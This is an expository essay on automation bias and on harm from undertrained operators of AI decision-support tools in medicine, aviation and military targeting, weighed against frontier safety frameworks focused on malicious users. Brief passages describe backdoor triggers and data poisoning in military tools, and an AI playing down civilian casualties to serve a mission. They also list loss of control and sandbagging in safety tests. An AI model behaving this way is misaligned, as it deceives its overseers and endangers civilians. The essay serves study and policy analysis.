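# Harm from well-meaning but undertrained operators of AI decision-support tools

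## Decision-support tools, their operators and the ways trust goes wrong

A decision-support tool is software that offers a finding, ranking or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. The operator is the person who uses the tool and acts on its output or passes it on. In a hospital, a program reads a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and prints a suggested diagnosis above the trace. An intelligence analyst uses an AI assistant that condenses a day's reports into a page. A targeting officer watches a display that marks each radar track as hostile or friendly. A detective submits a still from a security camera and gets back a ranked list of faces. In each case, a person makes the decision and is accountable for it.

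Malicious users can use decision-support tools to cause harm, but well-meaning operators can also cause harm by mistake. For example, a doctor might treat a patient for a heart attack they are not having because the printout named one. To decide how much attention each danger deserves and where to put safeguards, organisations use a threat model, which is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route and how badly. The risk from operator error depends heavily on whether there is a downstream check, meaning a later review that can stop the error before it causes harm.

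### Three kinds of well-meaning operator

Undertrained operators may not know what a confidence score means or which cases the developer excluded. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed automated systems without adequately training users, clearly explaining the systems' limits or setting policies on their use. They also cite behavioural research in which people who knew nothing about a technology tended to fear it, while people with a little familiarity became overconfident about what it could do. An operator who has had only a short demonstration may therefore be worse prepared than one who has had none.

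The competent-but-naive operator is skilled at the job, does not know how the tool fails and intends no harm. A radiologist with twenty years' practice can read scans very well and still not know that the software misses one type of tumour more often than others. Professional skill helps the operator spot a wrong answer, but only if something prompts a second look.

The curious operator tries a tool on tasks it was not approved or tested for. An analyst might use translation software on intercepted messages in a dialect that was not included in its trials. The output looks the same as usual, but the accuracy figure in the manual no longer applies. The same person can be both undertrained and curious.

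### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, which trust guides but does not determine. An officer with ten seconds to decide may follow a display she doubts, and a nurse may ignore a program he trusts because it takes too long to open.

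Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's actual reliability. Overtrust is believing a tool more reliable than it is. Lee and See also ask whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the tool as a whole. A program might measure heart rate almost perfectly but recognise a rare rhythm badly, and a doctor who trusts both outputs equally is trusting at least one of them too much or too little.

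Automation bias is the behaviour of relying on a tool's output more than its accuracy warrants. Overtrust is one cause. Operators make commission errors when they act on wrong advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a tool's advice when following it would have been better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes then discounted it, although it outperformed human judgement.

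Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias by whether the operator consulted the contrary evidence. In the weak form, which they treat as a kind of negligence, the operator follows the tool without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, which they treat as misplaced deference, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the tool anyway. They do not count following the tool as automation bias if no contrary evidence was available or if the workload left no reasonable chance to check. That limit is sensible, but it excludes some of the harm done by well-meaning operators.

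### Counting the four outcomes

An experimenter who knows the correct answer to every case can sort each piece of advice by whether it was right and whether the person followed it. When the tool flags nothing, that counts as advice that nothing is wrong. The last column of the table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Usual research term | Illustrative count in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
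| Right advice followed | Correct adherence | 912 |
| Right advice rejected | Under-reliance | 38 |
| Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance | 30 |
| Wrong advice rejected | Corrective override | 20 |

Suppose a person working alone gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a tool gives the right advice in 950 of them. Working with the tool, the person rejects 4% of the right advice, which causes 38 errors, and accepts 60% of the wrong advice, which causes 30. Total errors fall from 150 to 68, but 30 of those 68 came from accepting the tool's wrong advice. This calculation assumes that the person is always wrong when rejecting right advice and always right when rejecting wrong advice.

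Some of those 30 errors would have happened without the tool. If the person's unaided mistakes fall evenly across the cases, the person alone would have made 7 or 8 errors in the 50 cases that the tool gets wrong. The tool then adds about 22 errors in those cases and removes about 104 elsewhere. A hospital would be right to keep the tool based on these totals, even though the 22 or so patients affected by the added errors would have been safer without it.

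Using the tool also reduces errors only while it stays accurate. If the same operator, accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates, uses the tool on material where it is right only 70% of the time, they will make 28 errors by rejecting right advice and 180 by accepting wrong advice. The total is 208, compared with 150 if they had worked alone. The break-even point is about 80% accuracy. Curious operators run this risk because nothing on the screen shows when accuracy has fallen below that point.

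Real participants can be much worse than this invented one at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall recommendation followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. They responded appropriately in 61.8% of cases, whereas accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. With the most detailed display, appropriate responses rose to 66.9%, but only because people accepted more advice of both kinds. They followed 77.4% of the right advice and rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, so commission errors rose even though the overall score improved.

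Researchers disagree about what to count as over-reliance, and the definition they choose changes the rate they report. The simplest method counts every acceptance of wrong advice. A stricter scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, records the person's own answer before the advice appears. It counts over-reliance only when someone had the right answer and switched after seeing wrong advice. This isolates the tool's contribution, but the procedure is somewhat artificial. Few doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the tool's advice, and doing so may itself make people more careful.

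### From the cockpit to the clinic

Concern about these errors began in aviation. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defined four terms that researchers still use. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is, and when it is rare enough, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, so operators learn to ignore it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

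Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center, tested people in flight simulators. Their paper with colleagues, *Automation bias* (1998), studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and described the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In one set of simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire, and the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

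Those trials had no group flying without the automation, so they could not show how much of the error the aid caused. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, included such a group. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a bank of gauges and a map. The flights included 100 events. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

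Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 (65%), even though the gauges in front of them were correct. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aided students made about 11.3 errors each, 6.4 of them on the twelve events where the aid was silent or wrong. The unaided students made about 16.3 errors each, almost none of them on those twelve events. As in the invented example above, the aid reduced the number of errors, but most of those that remained were on events where it failed.

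The participants were students earning course credit, with no passengers or careers at risk, so the exact rates are weak evidence for how often such errors occur in a hospital ward or command post. The 65% figure also has no control group, because participants working without the tool received no instructions from it. The omission result is stronger because both groups faced identical events.

### Why people follow wrong advice

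Skitka and Mosier favoured the explanation that relying on the tool saves effort. The tool gives an answer at once, but to check it the operator has to find and weigh other evidence, which usually only confirms the tool's answer. The operator begins to skip the check, first when busy and then out of habit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people that fits this account. Participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

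Human-factors researchers long attributed automation bias to divided attention, holding that it appears only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested that view in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review that screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing rather than monitoring and when the tool's answer was complicated to check. They concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of the decision, whether or not the person is also doing other tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment with prescribing software, is consistent with their finding on multitasking, since interrupting participants made no difference to their omission or commission errors. Harder prescribing tasks made no difference either, which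 fits less well with the conclusion about mental load.

People also hand over responsibility to the computer. Psychologists have known for decades that people work less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka suggested that a computer can count as a member of the group. In the 1999 experiment, students made more errors if they felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map, or if they believed that following it made them more accurate (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). The students reported these beliefs in a questionnaire afterwards, so the correlations cannot show whether the beliefs came before the errors. Skitka added that many people see the computer as an authority that is smarter than they are.

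People check a tool less when it is usually accurate. If a tool errs once in 200 cases rather than once in 20, an operator who checks every output finds errors a tenth as often, and the habit of checking is harder to sustain. Goddard's doctoral thesis contains the full version of a systematic review that she and colleagues published in 2012. She found several studies in which highly but not perfectly reliable tools made operators complacent. People sometimes performed better with less reliable tools because they stayed alert. In one study in the review, operators became worse at monitoring a system as they grew familiar with it. Improving a tool therefore reduces its errors but makes operators less likely to catch each one that remains.

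Overtrust does not explain all of these errors. In Skitka's study, students who used the aid thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people err because they think the machine is infallible. Alberdi (2009) makes a related objection to the word "over-reliance", which suggests a single fault of attitude even though several processes can lead a person to miss what an alerting system failed to flag. Managers who accept the word may choose a remedy that does not address some of those processes.

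Most of this evidence comes from older software that produced alarms, marks and short text. Current tools write fluent paragraphs. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes it as plausible that confident prose makes automation bias worse, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

### How often it happens

Goddard's review began with 13,821 references and ended with 74 studies, most of them from health care and aviation. Only four were similar enough to pool. In three, clinicians read ECGs with or without a computer's interpretation, and in the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. When the computer's output was wrong, people who saw it were 26% more likely, in relative terms, to decide wrongly than people who did not (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). They made 231 wrong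 decisions out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) among people who did not see it. Counting how often people followed wrong advice would have attributed all 231 errors to the computer, even though many clinicians got these hard cases wrong without it.

The consequences can be larger than the average suggests. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 residents who saw a mistaken computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 residents who saw the same trace without the reading.

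Goddard considered switching from a right answer to a wrong one the clearest sign of automation bias. Four studies recorded such switches, in 6% to 11% of cases. Again, the tools mostly helped. In the study with the 6% figure, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 12% of cases, a net gain of six percentage points. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. None of the four studies had a control group for this measure, so clinicians may have made some of the switches even without the tool.

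Experience gives partial protection. In several of the studies Goddard reviewed, task novices were more prone to the bias, though they also gained most from the tools. Physicians with longer practice recognised bad advice more often. But experience is not a reliable safeguard, since Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

These studies do not give a single rate of automation bias. Lyell and Coiera complained that researchers report the bias in widely differing ways and that few test it for statistical significance against a control condition. In some settings, the opposite error, failing to adopt correct AI advice, is more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people answering questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they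 had started with the right answer. But when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned more than 10% of their right answers.

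## The case for putting malicious users first

The clinicians, pilots and students in these experiments all wanted to get the answer right. But the companies that build the most capable AI models design their strictest safeguards to stop people who want to do harm, or AI systems with harmful goals. They argue that a deliberate attack could kill far more people than a doctor's or analyst's mistake, and that society already has ways of dealing with such mistakes.

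### Sorting risks by intent

People who write about AI risk often classify it by whether anyone meant the harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by people with malicious motives, such as someone who fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accidents happen when AI systems behave in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

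Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining how a technology changes the pressures on people and how those pressures shape the technology. One of their examples is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

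An operator who wrongly trusts a tool fits poorly into this scheme. She has no bad motive, so her error is not malicious use. The accident perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it, concerns whether a more patient, competent or cautious engineer could have prevented the harm, and she is not an engineer. The structural perspective covers the pressures on her but not what she knows about the tool.

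A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean that much of the danger of catastrophe may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

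### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah later led the paper that makes the fullest case for concentrating on adversaries, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and only severe harm, defined as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It sorts these risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because a hostile person, a hostile machine and an honest error need different defences.

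In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm without the AI knowing that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because nobody told it the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues note that these four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

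They then set mistakes and structural risks aside. They exclude mistakes because they think standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when nobody is trying to defeat it, and should work as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely", they write, though they concede that this is partly because severe harm is a high bar. Defences strong enough to stop an adversary, they add, should also stop an honest error. For the mistakes that remain, they recommend making AI more capable, keeping it out of extreme-stakes settings, checking its actions automatically before they take effect, and deploying it in stages.

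The paper names two settings where a mistake could still cause severe harm. An AI system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Armed forces might deploy unreliable AI because they fear falling behind a rival. Targeting officers work in the second setting, so the paper's own reasoning gives less cause to set their errors aside.

"Mistake" in this paper means the AI's mistake. When a doctor follows a wrong printout, both the software and the doctor have erred, and the four remedies mainly address the software. The category does not cover a doctor who misreads the confidence score on a correct printout. Shah and colleagues touch on the operator's problem when they observe that clinicians often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system with access only to digital records may decide badly. A doctor who knows about that gap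 can allow for it, but Shah and colleagues do not discuss how the doctor would learn of it.

### Why an attacker may deserve priority

An attacker looks for the worst thing a system can do and keeps trying until something works. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous instructions past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who tries once will probably fail, but someone who tries 300 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An average failure rate therefore indicates how often honest users will meet a fault, but understates what a determined attacker can achieve. Anthropic declines in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to guarantee that its protections against weapons misuse will always be adequate, because it faces "continually adaptive attackers". Shah and colleagues suggest giving the people who test a model's defences advantages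 such as full knowledge of those defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers do.

The reply is that operators' errors are not independent either. Every hospital that buys a tool also gets its flaws, so one flaw can mislead thousands of operators in the same way.

The largest harms also seem to require intent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that spreading the ability to create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones "could cause millions of deaths". Someone would have to design, produce and release the pathogen, and people rarely complete such a sequence by accident. A misread scan, by contrast, usually harms one patient. Shah and colleagues call it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm". But an operator who already controls a weapon can kill many people without a long sequence of steps, and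 small errors can add up. Estimating their total harm requires incident counts and a harm calculation, which come later.

Another argument is that people can learn from operators' errors as they occur, but not from the most severe misuse. A hospital that discovers a misdiagnosis can investigate it and change its procedures before the next patient arrives. Developers of self-driving cars work in a similar way, moving to riskier settings as they find and fix problems. Engineered pandemics are too harmful for this approach. Shah and colleagues give this as the reason for treating severe risks differently: "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". On this view, planners should use their limited foresight on harms that must be prevented the first time. The argument is weak because it assumes that operators' errors come to light. When a doctor misses a tumour because the software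 did not flag it, the patient's record looks like that of a healthy person, perhaps for years.

Professional institutions also catch and punish mistakes. A careless doctor can be sued or lose a licence, and a court can throw out a detective's evidence. These penalties should work well on people who already want to do the job properly, but someone planning mass murder may not care about them.

Shah and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the institutions that now restrain deliberate harm by giving more people expertise, helping attackers avoid detection, replacing the accomplices they would otherwise need, and changing faster than defences can. Yet they expect the institutions that prevent mistakes to keep working, "as long as we continue to apply these to AI systems". Much of the disagreement is about whether that condition will hold. Uber's engineers, for example, switched off an emergency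 brake. Liability has a similar limit, since a court can punish an operator for missing a failure that nobody taught her to expect, but only after the harm has occurred.

Progress in AI might also reduce harm from mistakes while increasing harm from misuse. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so better systems should make fewer of them. The harm from mistakes may fall more slowly than their number, however, because operators check reliable tools less. A more capable system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think this is avoidable in principle.

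### Which risks the threat models list

These arguments have shaped how AI companies plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies for their most advanced models. Each policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. The policies include Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and those from Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says the older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

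The European Commission released its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The table lists the risks in each document. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Document | Risks listed | Is operator error listed? |
|---|---|---|
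| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy; underperforming in safety tests; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | No |
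| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offence; CBRN attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | No |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks that the provider identifies | Not by name |

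The definitions behind these lists mostly assume an adversary. Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. OpenAI divides its safeguards into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model, alongside security controls. Anthropic's wording is broader. It recommends that developers show that a model will not make users significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which could include harm caused by carelessness. But the protections it describes are meant to stop people who try to steal a model or use prompts to get around its restrictions.

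OpenAI explains most clearly how a risk gets onto its list. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Net new means nobody could have produced the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Doctors followed wrong computer readings long before 2021, so most operator error would fail the "net new" test however much harm it did.

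OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a lower bar that includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident. If a tool led 500 hospitals to make one fatal error each, no single incident would reach 50 deaths, but one airstrike on a misidentified building could. A per-incident threshold therefore excludes most medical errors but can include some military ones.

The companies don't necessarily think operator error is harmless. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider safety practices. OpenAI notes that its safeguards address many risks below its threshold for severe harm.

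Still, being on the list matters because a listed risk can lead a company to halt development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. None of the company documents ties a comparable step to how often operators accept wrong advice.

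The EU code leaves more room to cover operator error. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" over the definition of systemic risk before settling on the named risks in the table. Companies that sign must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they draw up their own list from broad types of risk, including risks to public health and safety, with major accidents among the examples. A provider could list operator error if it judged the harm large enough. However, the safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models, and other parts of the AI Act govern the finished systems that a hospital or police force uses.

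The companies' choices have also influenced legislators. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York.

### Where the International AI Safety Report puts automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by Bengio and colleagues with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The report includes automation bias under human autonomy, alongside the worry that relying on AI weakens critical thinking.

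The chapter on malicious use runs to 26 pages and the part on human autonomy to seven. The page counts are weak evidence of how the report ranks the two, because the 2026 edition was deliberately narrowed to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities, and automation bias is decades old. The placement has a more practical effect, which is to split a single injury between two categories. When a tool gives a wrong answer and a doctor accepts it, the wrong answer falls under malfunctions and the acceptance under systemic risks, but a hospital trying to prevent the injury has to deal with both at once.

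## The case for giving well-meaning operators equal weight

Other writers on AI risk, most of them defence specialists, think planners pay too little attention to honest users. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, agrees that it matters whether AI systems share human values, but suggests that the people working with them may be the bigger risk. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology.

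These writers mostly compare operators' errors with machine failures and rarely with malicious use, so the case for equal weight rests on arguments they made for a slightly different purpose.

### Authorised people and shared mistakes

A hospital has thousands of staff who want to do their jobs properly and very few, if any, who want to hurt people with its software. The usual defences include access controls, which keep out people without a login, and AI models' refusals of dangerous requests, such as how to grow a pathogen. Both work by detecting people or requests that should not be there, so neither helps when a cardiologist asks an ordinary question and believes a wrong answer. This is an exception to Shah and colleagues' expectation that defences against adversaries will also stop honest errors. Other staff may then act on the cardiologist's wrong diagnosis because of her authority,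 when they would have questioned it from a stranger.

Policy can have the same blind spot. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls these tools a neglected source of military risk. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that suggests targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject policymakers' presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. In their example, an AI system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, and an analyst picks one. A person still authorises the strike, but the software has already shaped the options.

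Operators who use the same model may also make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model cannot. Shared mistakes can make a later check useless. Suppose an analyst and a reviewer each miss one wrong report in ten. If their misses are independent, one wrong report in a hundred gets past both. If the same model misleads them both about the same reports, one in ten gets past both.

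### Speed and hidden sources

AI lets organisations make more decisions in less time. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how it used AI to synthesise intelligence and help prioritise targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) predicts that short decision windows and automation bias will turn human supervision at this pace into rubber-stamping. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 gave a similar warning, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

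A fluent answer can also hide where its information came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without questioning the source. With AI, she said, it is easier to feel confident and there is "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". When a chatbot condenses ten reports into a paragraph, a sentence based on a satellite photograph can look exactly like one based on a rumour, or one the chatbot made up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that operators check less when a system merges several steps of analysis into a single recommendation.

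Schneider thinks the least expert users will be the most confident. Her essay *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, whose headline names human incompetence as the main danger of military AI, draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill at a task tend to overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes. Her evidence includes a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command systems. Players were told that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear, but they "wished away the uncertainty". Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were more inclined to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

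Schneider expects young soldiers and inexperienced leaders to make similar mistakes with AI advice. She also worries that they will either believe everything the machine tells them or believe none of it and be unable to act. The wargame is only indirect evidence for this, because its players overrated a weapon they badly wanted to work rather than accepting a false answer from a decision-support tool. The direct evidence on experience, from Goddard's review and Mosier's pilots, is mixed.

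### How attackers exploit honest operators

Rosen and Anderson-Samways divide the failures of military decision-support tools into technical and institutional ones. The technical failures do not involve operator error. An adversary might corrupt the training data, feed the system false sensor readings or plant a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave in combat. The system might also pursue something other than what its operators want, for example by playing down civilian casualties because they would complicate the mission. In the institutional failures, operators over-trust the output, accept it more readily when it fits their expectations, leave the reasoning to the system and gradually lose the skill to do the assessment themselves.

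An attack that feeds false sensor readings to a decision-support tool may depend on operators who don't check its output. The readings cause a wrongful strike only if someone acts on them, so training operators to check the output also helps protect against attackers. This is a good argument against ranking malicious users as a far greater risk than honest operators.

The memo has four recommendations for the Pentagon:

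1. Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, with a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and legal reviews of the systems.
2. Pay for more testing and for research into making the systems reliable and secure.
3. Set purchasing standards, which could require systems to produce an accurate, readable record of their reasoning.
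4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff in how the systems fail.

The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the memo's warning that people cannot easily verify recommendations under time pressure. Reviewing every target carefully takes time, and armies buy these systems partly to save time. Kahn is more sceptical that adding a human makes a system safer. She points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it better and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

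### Predictable mistakes as design faults

Engineers in other fields already treat honest mistakes as something the maker must plan for. Medical-device standards define a "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. The term replaced "user error" because the older phrase implies that the user is to blame. Makers must look for likely use errors and reduce them through design first, then use warnings and training for the remaining risks.

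Use error includes a nurse pressing the wrong button on a confusing screen and a doctor misreading a confidence score. It does not include malfunctions, or deliberate violations that no reasonable interface could have prevented. Following wrong advice is a borderline case. The wrong output is a software failure, but if the maker relied on the doctor to catch it, accepting it is arguably a use error too.

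Product-safety law has a related idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". European machinery law defines it as using a machine in a way that its instructions do not intend but that may result from predictable human behaviour. The EU's AI Act defines it similarly for AI systems. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse alongside those of intended use, and to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias.

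The phrase would cover an analyst who runs translation software on an untested dialect only if the maker could reasonably have predicted that use. It does not cover accepting a wrong answer on an approved task, which falls under the risks of intended use. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little protection against errors by targeting officers or most intelligence analysts.

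American regulators applied the same idea to Tesla's Autopilot, which assists drivers but does not replace them. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. The update came with no training, and drivers could choose to ignore its safety features. The regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

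Kahn and colleagues think makers are only partly responsible. They trace automation bias to the user, the design and the organisation, and illustrate the organisation's role by comparing how the US Army and Navy handled two similar missile-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* puts more weight on design, arguing that human oversight in the moment cannot reliably make up for a badly built system.

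These precedents weaken one of the companies' reasons for leaving operator error off their lists. OpenAI's "net new" test excludes long-standing harms, but a device maker who sees users repeat a mistake for years has a reason to redesign the device. However, the precedents do not show that honest mistakes deserve the same weight as deliberate attacks, because they do not require makers to rank one against the other.

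### Tools that nobody approved

Device rules also depend on what the maker says the software is for. In the EU, software intended for diagnosis must pass a conformity assessment before doctors use it on patients. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) explains that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have not been through one. Doctors use them for diagnosis anyway. One doctor in the survey entered a patient's anonymised history, examination findings and test results into ChatGPT and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Others were simply curious, and several had programmed their own tools to see what AI would produce. The survey ran from December 2023 to January 2024 and included only doctors who already used AI, so it describes their reasons but not how many doctors do this.

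The best figures come from a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs), reported in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025). A quarter had used generative AI in their clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier. Of the 249 users, 27% had asked it for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options. Among all respondents, 95% had received no training in it from their employer. The respondents were members of a website for doctors, so the figures for all GPs may differ.

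Most of these doctors were not breaking a rule. Only 3% of respondents said their employer had prohibited the tools, while 85% said their employer had not encouraged them. GPs whose employers had banned the tools were more likely to use them, but that group numbered about 35, and some employers may have banned the tools because staff were already using them.

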